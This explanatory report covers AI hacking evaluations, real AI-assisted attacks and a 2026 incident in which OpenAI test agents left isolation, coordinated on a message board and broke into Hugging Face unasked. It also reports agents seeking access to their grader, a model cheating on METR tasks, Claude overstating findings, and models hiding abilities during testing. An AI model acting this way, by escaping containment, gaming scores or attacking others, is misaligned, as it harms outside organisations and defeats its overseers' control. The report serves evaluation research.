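In March 2025, Palisade and the training company Hack The Box held a competition in which AI agents and human teams attempted the same 20 puzzles over 48 hours. Petrov and Volkov (2025) report in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that they chose the difficulty so that Palisade's 2024 agent would solve about half the puzzles. It solved 14, and four of the other six agents solved 19. The prize money totaled $7,500.

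One of the four was also Palisade's. It was Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made coding agent, with a prompt for hacking puzzles. The makers of another, CAI, had spent about 500 hours developing it, while an individual contestant reached the same score after 17 hours of work. The puzzles were too easy to show whether the extra hours had helped. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), by CAI's makers, acknowledges this and presents speed as CAI's main advantage. CAI captured its last flag half an hour before the next AI team did.

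A harder competition later that month separated the agents more clearly. CAI solved 20 of 62 puzzles, and Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. About two-thirds of the puzzles required the agent to connect to another machine, which Palisade's scaffolds were not built to do. If Palisade had tested only its own agents, its best result would have been 8% instead of 32%.

Teams chose their own models as well as their scaffolds, so the competitions don't isolate the effect of either. They also attracted only some of the available talent. Petrov and Volkov invited nine companies that build hacking agents, and none took part.

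### Three scaffolds on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds in a controlled test of five newer models. It used 139 questions from a benchmark for general assistants, which require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each model had three attempts at each question with each scaffold. The first scaffold was ReAct. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. The third made the model write a complete plan before it could use any tools.

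The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold:

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the harder questions, Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. ReAct had helped most in Palisade's work but was the weakest of the three methods for Opus.

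The 28-point gap excludes attempts that a software fault interrupted, and it falls to 14 points if those count as failures. ReAct also had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds both had a search tool and a text editor. Those two gave Opus almost equal advantages over ReAct, so the tools may explain much of the difference. Haiku's results are better evidence that the sequence of steps matters. On the easier questions, it scored 23% when it had to plan everything first, well below its score with the planner, actor and rater, which had the same tools.

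To save money, Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering. Scaffolds that add planning might help less when a model already plans for itself.

### Do better models need less help?

Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less to more capable models. Among the three Claude models, this held on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. The scaffold barely affected GPT-5.5's score on either set.

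Results on software tasks are also mixed. Starace cites earlier scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, of 33% with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, gives results between 73.2% and 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 with three scaffolds. The spread fell from 29 points to about 4, but the earlier comparison included a weak set-up, while the later one used three well-developed scaffolds and mixed two versions of the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points on the same benchmark when Grok 4 moved from a public scaffold to its developer's own.

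Small experiments can make scaffold effects look larger than they are. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on 15 simulated customer-service tasks ranged from 40% to 67% across four scaffolds. That difference is only four tasks, and rerunning another model under identical conditions changed its score by two tasks.

Average scores can also hide a scaffold's effect. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that scaffolds can change which tasks an agent solves without changing how many. Suppose a model solves tasks 1 to 50 out of 100 with one scaffold and tasks 26 to 75 with another. It scores 50% both times, yet it can do at least 75 of the tasks. A tester who used only one scaffold would wrongly conclude that the model can't do 25 of those. The study also measured how closely model rankings matched across scaffolds, on a scale where 1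 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though both estimates are imprecise.

Scaffolds probably matter less once the tasks are easy for a model, partly because two scaffolds that both score above 95% can't differ by more than five points. But the evidence gives no reason to expect the gap between scaffolds to disappear on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which matter most in a test for dangerous capabilities.

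### Academic studies of old models

Many published studies use a model weaker than the best available, as well as a weak set-up. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. They used an index of general capability to compare each paper's strongest model with the best one available at the time of testing. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

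The size of the gap is uncertain because fewer than a fifth of the papers with available full text gave a test date. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the rest ran their tests 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may come from more careful researchers, or the 180-day assumption may overstate the gap for the others.

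Most papers also omitted the details a reader would need to judge how fully the tests drew out the models' abilities. Of 524 full papers on models with a reasoning mode, 111 (21%) reported whether it was on. Only 5.6% of the papers on models that could use tools reported whether the models were given any. Yet by the audit's estimate, about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

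Small handicaps can compound. If a study makes nine poor choices with independent effects, and each preserves 90% of performance, only 39% remains (0.9^9). Real handicaps interact, so this is an illustration, not an estimate. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so if a paper found an old model bad at diagnosis, its finding may still hold for new models.

### Picking the best answer afterwards

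Even a well-configured test may understate what someone could achieve by combining several models. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks. They calculated the score of an imaginary "oracle" that always picks the model most likely to answer each question correctly. It made 54% fewer errors than the best single model. An oracle that picked a correct answer whenever there was one among all the answers made 82% fewer.

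Picking the best model after seeing the results inflates its score unless the researcher corrects for luck. Suppose 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and each tries it ten times. On average, the luckiest model will succeed on about 79% of its tries. Fowler and colleagues corrected for this when they estimated the 54%.

Even after correction, the 82% is hypothetical because it assumes an oracle, a judge that never errs and costs nothing. On the command-line jobs in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best single model scored 40.8%, and choosing the ideal model for each job raised this to 49.0%. Running every model ten times and having the perfect judge choose raised it to 74.2%, but the average cost per job rose from about $2.60 to $123. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which has an interest in sending questions to the most suitable model.

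The assumption that someone can always tell which attempt succeeded is more realistic in hacking than in most work, because an attacker who tries ten agents can see which one retrieved the password or file.

### Which failures count

An assessor can't try every scaffold, so METR, formerly ARC Evals, published guidelines for estimating what moderately better elicitation would achieve. The assessor reads the record of each failed attempt and sorts the failures into three kinds:

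| Kind of failure | Example | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left | Fixes the problem and reruns the task, or counts it as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on practice tasks, then lets any failures in the final test stand |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Chooses either treatment |

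Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. Of the 40 failures, 15 are spurious, 10 are tradeoffs and 15 are real. The score is 60%, but the assessor should report at least 75%, or 85% if the tradeoffs also count as fixable.

Palisade's trouble with external machines in the second competition would probably count as a spurious failure, since it came from the scaffold. Repetitive behaviour is harder to classify. The guidelines list it as spurious, but the Princeton agent kept repeating itself however many turns it had. If an assessor calls that spurious and no simple fix exists, the corrected score will be too high.

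METR calls the guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not tried the whole procedure when it published them. To guard against inflated scores, the assessor develops fixes on practice tasks and measures the result on separate test tasks. A much higher score on the practice tasks suggests that the fixes don't generalize. The guidelines also treat a drop in the score after the assessor excludes or reruns attempts as a warning, because it suggests that someone is trying to make the model look safe.

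### When failed elicitation sets a limit

Redwood Research's proposed upper limit on misuse holds only if the red team is more capable than the attackers it stands in for. The competitions show that this condition is hard to meet. Although Palisade specialized in this work, a limit based on its agents would have been 5 solved puzzles, and CAI solved 20.

The limit also holds only while the model and the methods around it stay the same. When someone publishes a better scaffold, the developer has to repeat the elicitation. Repeating it helps while the model remains on the developer's servers, because the developer can respond to a worse result. Once anyone can download the model, the developer can't recall the copies, even if a later test reveals the danger.

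Redwood treats a model that hides its abilities as a separate problem. A developer can train the model to do its best on some dangerous tasks and then test it on others. But suppose the developer trains on five tasks and tests on another five, and the model deliberately fails only one of the ten. If that task is in the test set, training never penalizes the deception, and the developer underestimates what the model can do. A larger or more skilled red team doesn't necessarily solve this.

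### Whose skill does the score measure?

If elicitation has no limit, an assessor can eventually get almost any model to pass. In the extreme case, an expert solves the task and writes the solution into the prompt, so the score measures the expert's skill. Wei and colleagues ruled out outside help because it would obscure how much of the risk came from the model.

Palisade's results partly support the objection. GPT-4o mini solved 71 tasks with the final scaffold, while the larger GPT-4o solved 43 in ten attempts with the original design. A stronger model still did the planning, but on these puzzles the scaffold seems to have mattered more than the choice between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

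For misuse, though, an assessor often wants to know what a skilled person and a model can do together. The tester can separate the two contributions by also measuring what the person achieves without the model. If an expert solves 50 of 100 tasks alone and 60 with an agent, the agent has added 10. If a novice goes from 2 to 60 with the same agent, it has added 58. When a scaffold has already been published, the tester doesn't need to separate out its author's skill, because a novice can download the scaffold.

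The objection to tuned scaffolds is stronger when comparing models, since a model whose developer spends months tuning its scaffold will beat a rival whose scaffold gets an afternoon of tuning. A common scaffold is fairer for comparisons, though it may suit one model better than another. To estimate what an attacker could do, the assessor needs the best score and the effort behind it, such as 19 of 20 puzzles solved after 17 hours of one person's work.

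## Real networks: the 2025 espionage campaign and a university penetration test

A hacking puzzle always has a solution, because its designer put one there. A real network may not have one, but it may contain old machines and forgotten passwords that no designer would think to add. Two cases from 2025 show how agents handled real networks: a spying operation that used Anthropic's Claude and an authorized attack on a university.

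### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organizations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It banned the group's accounts as it found them, and the hackers might otherwise have broken into more organizations.

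Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and decided when to move from studying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to get further in, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

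Anthropic inferred the 80–90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests to Claude, and could not see what the hackers did elsewhere. The figure also seems to leave out building the framework that ran the agents. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the system.

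Suppose that agents do 90 hours of a campaign's work and their operators do 10, which makes the agents' share 90%. If people also spent 200 hours building the framework, the agents' share of all the work falls to 30% (90 ÷ 300). If the group reuses the framework for ten such campaigns, the share rises to 75% (900 ÷ 1,200). Klein thought the 2025 espionage campaign would have taken a team of about ten without the agents.

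Claude often overstated its results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check what it told them. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Invented answers matter less in a capture-the-flag test because a computer rejects them immediately.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outside experts disputed how much of this was new and how much Claude had done alone. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were all standard and that defenders could already detect them. He also complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack for others to check. Klein replied that the company had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed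 out that outsiders still did not know how often people had intervened or which tasks ordinary software could have done.

In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubts the 90% figure and describes the operation as a hybrid in which people supervised the critical decisions. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considers the attacks themselves trivial but finds it worrying that an AI largely coordinated them.

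Most of these doubts are about how autonomously Claude acted, not whether the intrusions happened. Anthropic is the main source for both, and TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some researchers suspected a marketing tactic. But marketing would not explain why Anthropic also reported that Claude invented findings and that the success rate was low. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. The attackers' effort may partly explain the difference, since few ordinary users build a framework that skilled people find hard to make.

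### What the tests had suggested

Scores on Cybench, a widely used set of capture-the-flag tasks, give some idea of what people could have expected from models at the time. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) lists scores of 38% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same scaffold. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025.

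Lin and colleagues see a discrepancy between AI's middling benchmark scores and its successful use by real attackers, and they conclude that the benchmarks leave out much of what matters on live systems. The campaign is weak support for that view because it can't be compared cleanly with the tests. Anthropic did not name the Claude models that the hackers used. People approved each stage of the campaign and corrected mistakes, whereas a Cybench agent works alone. If "a handful" means five, the group succeeded against 17% of its targets, which is lower than any of these models' Cybench scores, but breaking into a government agency is a different task from finding a hidden string.

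Tests on simulated networks also don't show whether a model can help people break into real ones. Claude Opus 4.6, released months after the campaign, never completed "The Last Ones", the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network. It would be wrong to conclude from this that earlier Claude models could not help people break into a company. The test result may still be correct, because it measured whether the model could take over a network without help.

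### Ten professionals and a university network

Lin and colleagues' own experiment allows a better comparison, because they reported which models, scaffolds and target they used. They ran a penetration test, an authorized attack meant to find weaknesses so the owner can fix them. The target was a large research university's computer science network, with about 8,000 machines. Ten security professionals attacked it for a flat fee of $2,000 each, with up to ten hours of active work over four days. Several AI agents attacked the same network from the same kind of computer.

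The researchers had built one of these agents, ARTEMIS, for the study. In this scaffold, a supervising model divides the work among other agents, up to eight at a time in this test, and a separate module checks their findings before submitting them. One configuration used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used a mix of supervising models from three companies and Claude Sonnet 4 for the agents they supervised. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

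Each finding earned points for the severity of the flaw and for the technical skill needed to find and exploit it. The table shows selected places in the ranking:

| Rank | Participant | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
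| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-ranked professional | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

The better ARTEMIS configuration beat nine of the ten professionals. The team that built the agent also designed the scoring system, but the result does not depend much on how the scoring works. That configuration would have come second on severity alone, and third on technical skill or on the number of valid findings.

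ARTEMIS was less reliable than the professionals. Of the professionals' 71 findings, 69 were valid (97%), compared with 15 of the 22 from the two ARTEMIS configurations (68%). In one case, the agent reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

The often-quoted cost of $18 an hour is for the GPT-5 configuration, which came seventh. The configuration that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. Over ten hours at those rates, each valid finding cost about $30 for the cheaper configuration, $66 for the more expensive one and $87 for the average professional. The best professional's findings would have cost $46 each. These figures leave out the wages of the researcher who watched each agent and the time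 spent discarding false reports.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved some suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. But the attackers had less time than in a professional penetration test, which usually lasts one or two weeks. Each configuration ran only once, so luck may explain some of the differences between them.

### An advantage that the puzzles missed

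On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a simpler scaffold. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to chance. On the university network, the same model scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. The Cybench scores alone would have given no reason to prefer ARTEMIS.

The scaffolds differed most in how long they could keep working. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, declared itself finished in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent in just under two hours. Stopping early is a bigger handicap on a network with thousands of machines, where there is always something else to try, than on a puzzle with one machine and one answer.

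Three other scaffolds found nothing. Incalmo stalled while mapping the network, and Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4, the model that did most of the work in the ARTEMIS configuration that placed second. A tester who tried only Claude Code would have recorded no findings for that model. This partly answers Tentler's objection, because it shows that one group can get far more out of a model than another.

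Scores on the Cybench puzzles did not predict which model would do better on the university network, either. Using CyAgent, GPT-5 led Sonnet 4 by about 11 percentage points on Cybench, but on the network each model made four valid findings and Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher. With only one run each, the reversal could easily be due to chance.

A further experiment suggests that puzzles can also overstate an agent's ability. Lin and colleagues picked four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and asked the GPT-5 configuration to look for each one with five different levels of hint. It succeeded in 8 of the 20 trials and found each flaw at least once. With the strongest hints, it found three of the four. ARTEMIS could often exploit a flaw once it was told what to look for, so its main difficulty was recognizing the flaw. An agent given a capture-the-flag task already has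 part of this help, because it knows that a particular machine has a flaw worth looking for.

### What real targets add

Real networks contain weaknesses that nobody chose to put there. At the university, six of the ten professionals broke into a server with a modern web interface. An older server had the same flaw, but its encryption was so outdated that their browsers refused to open the page, and they gave up. Both ARTEMIS configurations got in because they worked from a command line, where the old encryption was only a minor obstacle. A puzzle designer would probably not think to include a server too outdated to open in a browser.

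Working from a command line also put ARTEMIS at a disadvantage. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical flaw through a graphical interface that ARTEMIS struggled to use. The agent reported some minor problems with the same software and moved on.

Leaked passwords are another kind of accidental weakness. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who collected passwords and access keys that developers had left inside 1.8 million phone apps and in online code. Most of the confirmed breaches linked to that criminal began with these credentials. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reported similar weaknesses in recent AI-assisted attacks, including passwords in published code, default passwords and services that require no login, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*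 (2026). A simulated network won't contain years of such staff mistakes unless its designers imitate them.

A larger network gives an attacker more chances but also more places to waste time. Suppose one machine in 1,000 has a flaw an agent can use. A network of 8,000 machines would then have about eight. An agent that gives up after 100 machines has about a 10% chance of reaching one of them (1 − 0.999^100), while an agent that examines all 8,000 is almost certain to.

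Defenders lower these odds. If they have a 0.05% chance of noticing and expelling the agent each time it examines a machine, the agent will find a flaw before it is expelled about two times in three (0.001 ÷ 0.0015). If the defenders' chance rises to 0.5%, the agent's falls to about one in six (0.001 ÷ 0.006). In a test without defenders, the same agent would almost certainly succeed.

An artificial target therefore probably makes the score too low for an agent that searches widely and patiently for other people's mistakes, especially where the defenders are inattentive, and too high for an agent that needs to know where to look or that attracts attention. The university test gives some evidence about how searching and knowing where to look affect the score, but almost none about the effect of defenders, because the IT staff let the attacks continue.

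### FrontierCyber

Irregular has tried to build a test that uses real targets and that others can repeat. Its *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that uses current phones, databases, browsers and other ordinary products, with no planted flaws. Each challenge fixes the product, the agent's starting position and the goal, such as reading a protected file. The agent has to find its own route and prove its success by retrieving a flag.

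Nobody knows in advance whether a challenge has a solution, so Irregular predicts its difficulty from features such as the complexity of the product and how thoroughly other people have already searched it for flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the company compares two OpenAI models on the same 226 challenges:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
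| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 (15%) | 86 (38%) |

Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. It also found and exploited several zero-days (flaws unknown to the product's maker) that Sol missed. The difficulty ratings look less reliable, because Sol did about equally well in the first three bands and Astra did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones.

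Irregular's simpler, artificial tasks barely distinguished the two models. Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once, while Sol had solved all 22 in the earlier tests described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Astra's average success rates were higher in two of the three categories, but Sol's were already 94% and 85% there, leaving little room to improve. A developer relying on those tasks alone could have missed most of the difference that appeared on real products.

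Sol solved only 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges (10%) in those earlier tests. Its score later rose to 15%. The 29 challenges that Irregular added after the earlier tests could explain the whole increase, but so could a better scaffold or flaws that had since become public. Irregular warns against comparing scores unless the models were tested on the same version of the benchmark at the same time, because products change and published flaws become easier to exploit.

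One of Sol's successes depended on this kind of change. A program's developers had published a fix 55 minutes before the test began, and Sol detected that the installed version still lacked it. Sol completed the challenge about five hours after the fix was published, while ordinary users had to wait four days for the next release. A benchmark built from old software and known flaws could not have included this opportunity.

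FrontierCyber still leaves out much of what makes a company hard to attack. Its challenges keep many of the products' own defences, but they don't require agents to avoid setting off alarms, which Irregular describes as a future addition. In one of Astra's successful browser attacks, Irregular had switched off a layer of protection that most users would have. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of an agent's skill at finding flaws in products than of its chances of breaking into a guarded network.

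### Attacks in 2026

Reports of attacks in which AI did the work itself, instead of advising a person, have become much more common. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports, lists no such attacks among 27 AI-related ones in 2024, 13 among 80 in 2025, and 79 among 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. The AI ran the attack on its own in only 25 of the 289 cases since 2023. The database includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up, so part of the rise may come from growing interest in the subject.

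Anthropic reported in September 2026 that every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now used the kind of operation it had first described in 2025. Its examples are the most notable cases it found, not typical misuse. In one, criminals stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work. The attackers in Anthropic's hacking cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no such activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models.

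Coordination seems to matter more than the attacker's own expertise. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration had replaced technical skill as what separated high-risk from low-risk attackers. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also describes campaigns in which autonomous agents broke into systems with standard tools. The university test also suggests this, since ARTEMIS organized its models' work better without adding to their knowledge of hacking. Free frameworks now offer similar organization, so an attacker no longer has to build what Klein called the hardest part.

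Attacks also depend less on human approval than they did. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from simple prompts to autonomous teams of agents. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google's analysts believe an operation against French websites was the first to run without a person at any stage. Reliability remains a problem. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably written by AI.

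In November, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents, The Hacker News reported. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, though neither caused major disruption. Failed attacks are less likely to be noticed and reported, so four in five is not a reliable estimate of how often agents succeed.

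## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: what the benchmark had not measured

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when hundreds of them left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to attack it. The agents chose the target themselves, whereas people had chosen the targets in the 2025 espionage campaign.

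### One agent, one flaw, two hours

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 898 tasks built from real security flaws. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs, 193 from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and 185 from V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and helped to run it.

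Each task covers one stage of an attack. The agent receives a program's source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. That input might only crash the program, but the agent has to retrieve a flag by turning the flaw into an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program's owner has forbidden. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and checks whether the exploit used the assigned flaw.

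In the main test, each agent worked alone, with standard defences off, and had one attempt of up to two hours at each task. Wang and colleagues then turned the defences on and repeated the tasks each agent had solved.

| Model | Flags captured by any route | Flags captured through the assigned flaw | Solved again with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
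| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's official score, shown in the middle column, was 17% of tasks solved. That overstates its chances against protected software, where it solved 5%, and understates what it could do with more time. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour, whereas Opus 4.6 had almost stopped within 30 minutes.

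The score also leaves out 69 flags that Mythos Preview captured, and 90 that GPT-5.5 captured, by exploiting a flaw other than the assigned one. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one. In rarer cases, it concluded that the assigned flaw could not be exploited and searched for a different way in. Wang and colleagues had good reasons to exclude these successes, since they wanted to compare agents on the same flaws and help defenders judge how serious a given flaw is. But they called the behaviour an important sign of capability, and they warned that some tasks might have no solution. Two months later, agents given such tasks searched much further from the assigned flaw.

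### What OpenAI had said about GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026, two days before the break-in. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the cyber ability of Sol, the strongest of them, as High but not Critical. A Critical model could either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. In OpenAI's tests, Sol was "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets".

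This judgement rested on more than short tests. In OpenAI's most open-ended test, Sol investigated browsers and other widely used software for days, following many leads in parallel. It found promising flaws but never built a complete attack. Its main weakness was deciding which leads deserved more work.

Outside testers reached similar conclusions. Irregular reported that Sol solved 7 of 11 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 28%. It also found that Sol did worse on tasks that needed long, coherent reasoning and was weak at coordinating an operation. The UK AI Security Institute found that Sol completed "The Last Ones" in 7 of 10 attempts. The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks if it was already inside and someone had directed it to attack.

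METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon on software tasks, but the model cheated on several of the most informative ones. Excluding the attempts where Sol cheated, METR estimated 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but did not consider this a robust measurement. METR's tests focused on what Sol could do, not on whether it would behave as intended.

In the system card, OpenAI did warn that its results were a lower bound and that longer runs or "novel interactions" might bring out more. It also reported that GPT-5.6 exceeded users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 in coding work, though still rarely.

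### Six days in July

The incident had already begun when OpenAI published the card. OpenAI's researchers had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, some running Sol and others an internal research model that the company never meant to release. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, and the three spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

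Some agents also gained access to the internet. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally exposed online. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of the systems that process users' datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

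Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July.

The warnings before the incident were a better guide to what the agents might do next than any ExploitGym score. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to ExploitGym agents that were communicating and probing the internal network, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed on 7 July. It now acknowledges that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

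### What an ExploitGym score leaves out

The July runs used the same kind of task as the published test, but in very different conditions:

| | Published test | July runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | One per task, working alone | About 1,200 in contact, out of tens of thousands |
| Time | Two hours | Several days for many agents |
| Resources | Supplied files and a restricted target | The internet, exposed logins and other organizations' computers |
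| Actions outside the task | Earned nothing | Included an attack on another company |

Cooperation let the agents divide the work. One became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled, nine had received work from the coordinator, directly or through other agents. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a job and telling others to stop.

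Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls this organization "a sprawling hierarchy", but the hierarchy often worked badly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. Another complained that someone had changed its work despite an instruction to leave it alone.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Nobody has tested this by running the same agents for the same time without contact. Many of the July agents also had far more than two hours, so extra time probably explains some of what they achieved. The incident shows that cooperation can matter a great deal, but the size of its effect has not been measured.

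Work also continued from one run to the next. The agent that started the message board was running low on budget when a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget appeared. The first agent sent the newcomer its notes, and the newcomer became the coordinator. Other agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments that could help only the rest. Such an agent would score zero on ExploitGym, the same as an agent that had achieved nothing.

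One agent's discovery made the next agent's job easier. OpenAI describes a Sol agent that ran code on a Hugging Face server by reproducing an exploit another agent had developed. Hugging Face's controls blocked its attempt to get further into the system. The episode doesn't show that Sol could have developed the exploit by itself. Irregular may have been right that Sol was weak at orchestration, but that weakness matters less when another agent can do the orchestrating.

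The benchmark also could not record what else an agent might try to achieve. Wijk and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest period. Of these, 97 wanted access to the program that would score their work, or information about it, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. An agent could have several motives. AI tools classified the agents' motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the results carefully.

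### One in ten thousand

Even if the agents had never communicated, launching so many would have made rare behaviour likely. The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, works for misconduct as well as for success. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking an outside company in any one run:

| Number of runs | Chance that it happens at least once | Average number of times |
|---|---|---|
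| 20 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 898 | 8.6% | 0.09 |
| 20,000 | 86% | 2 |

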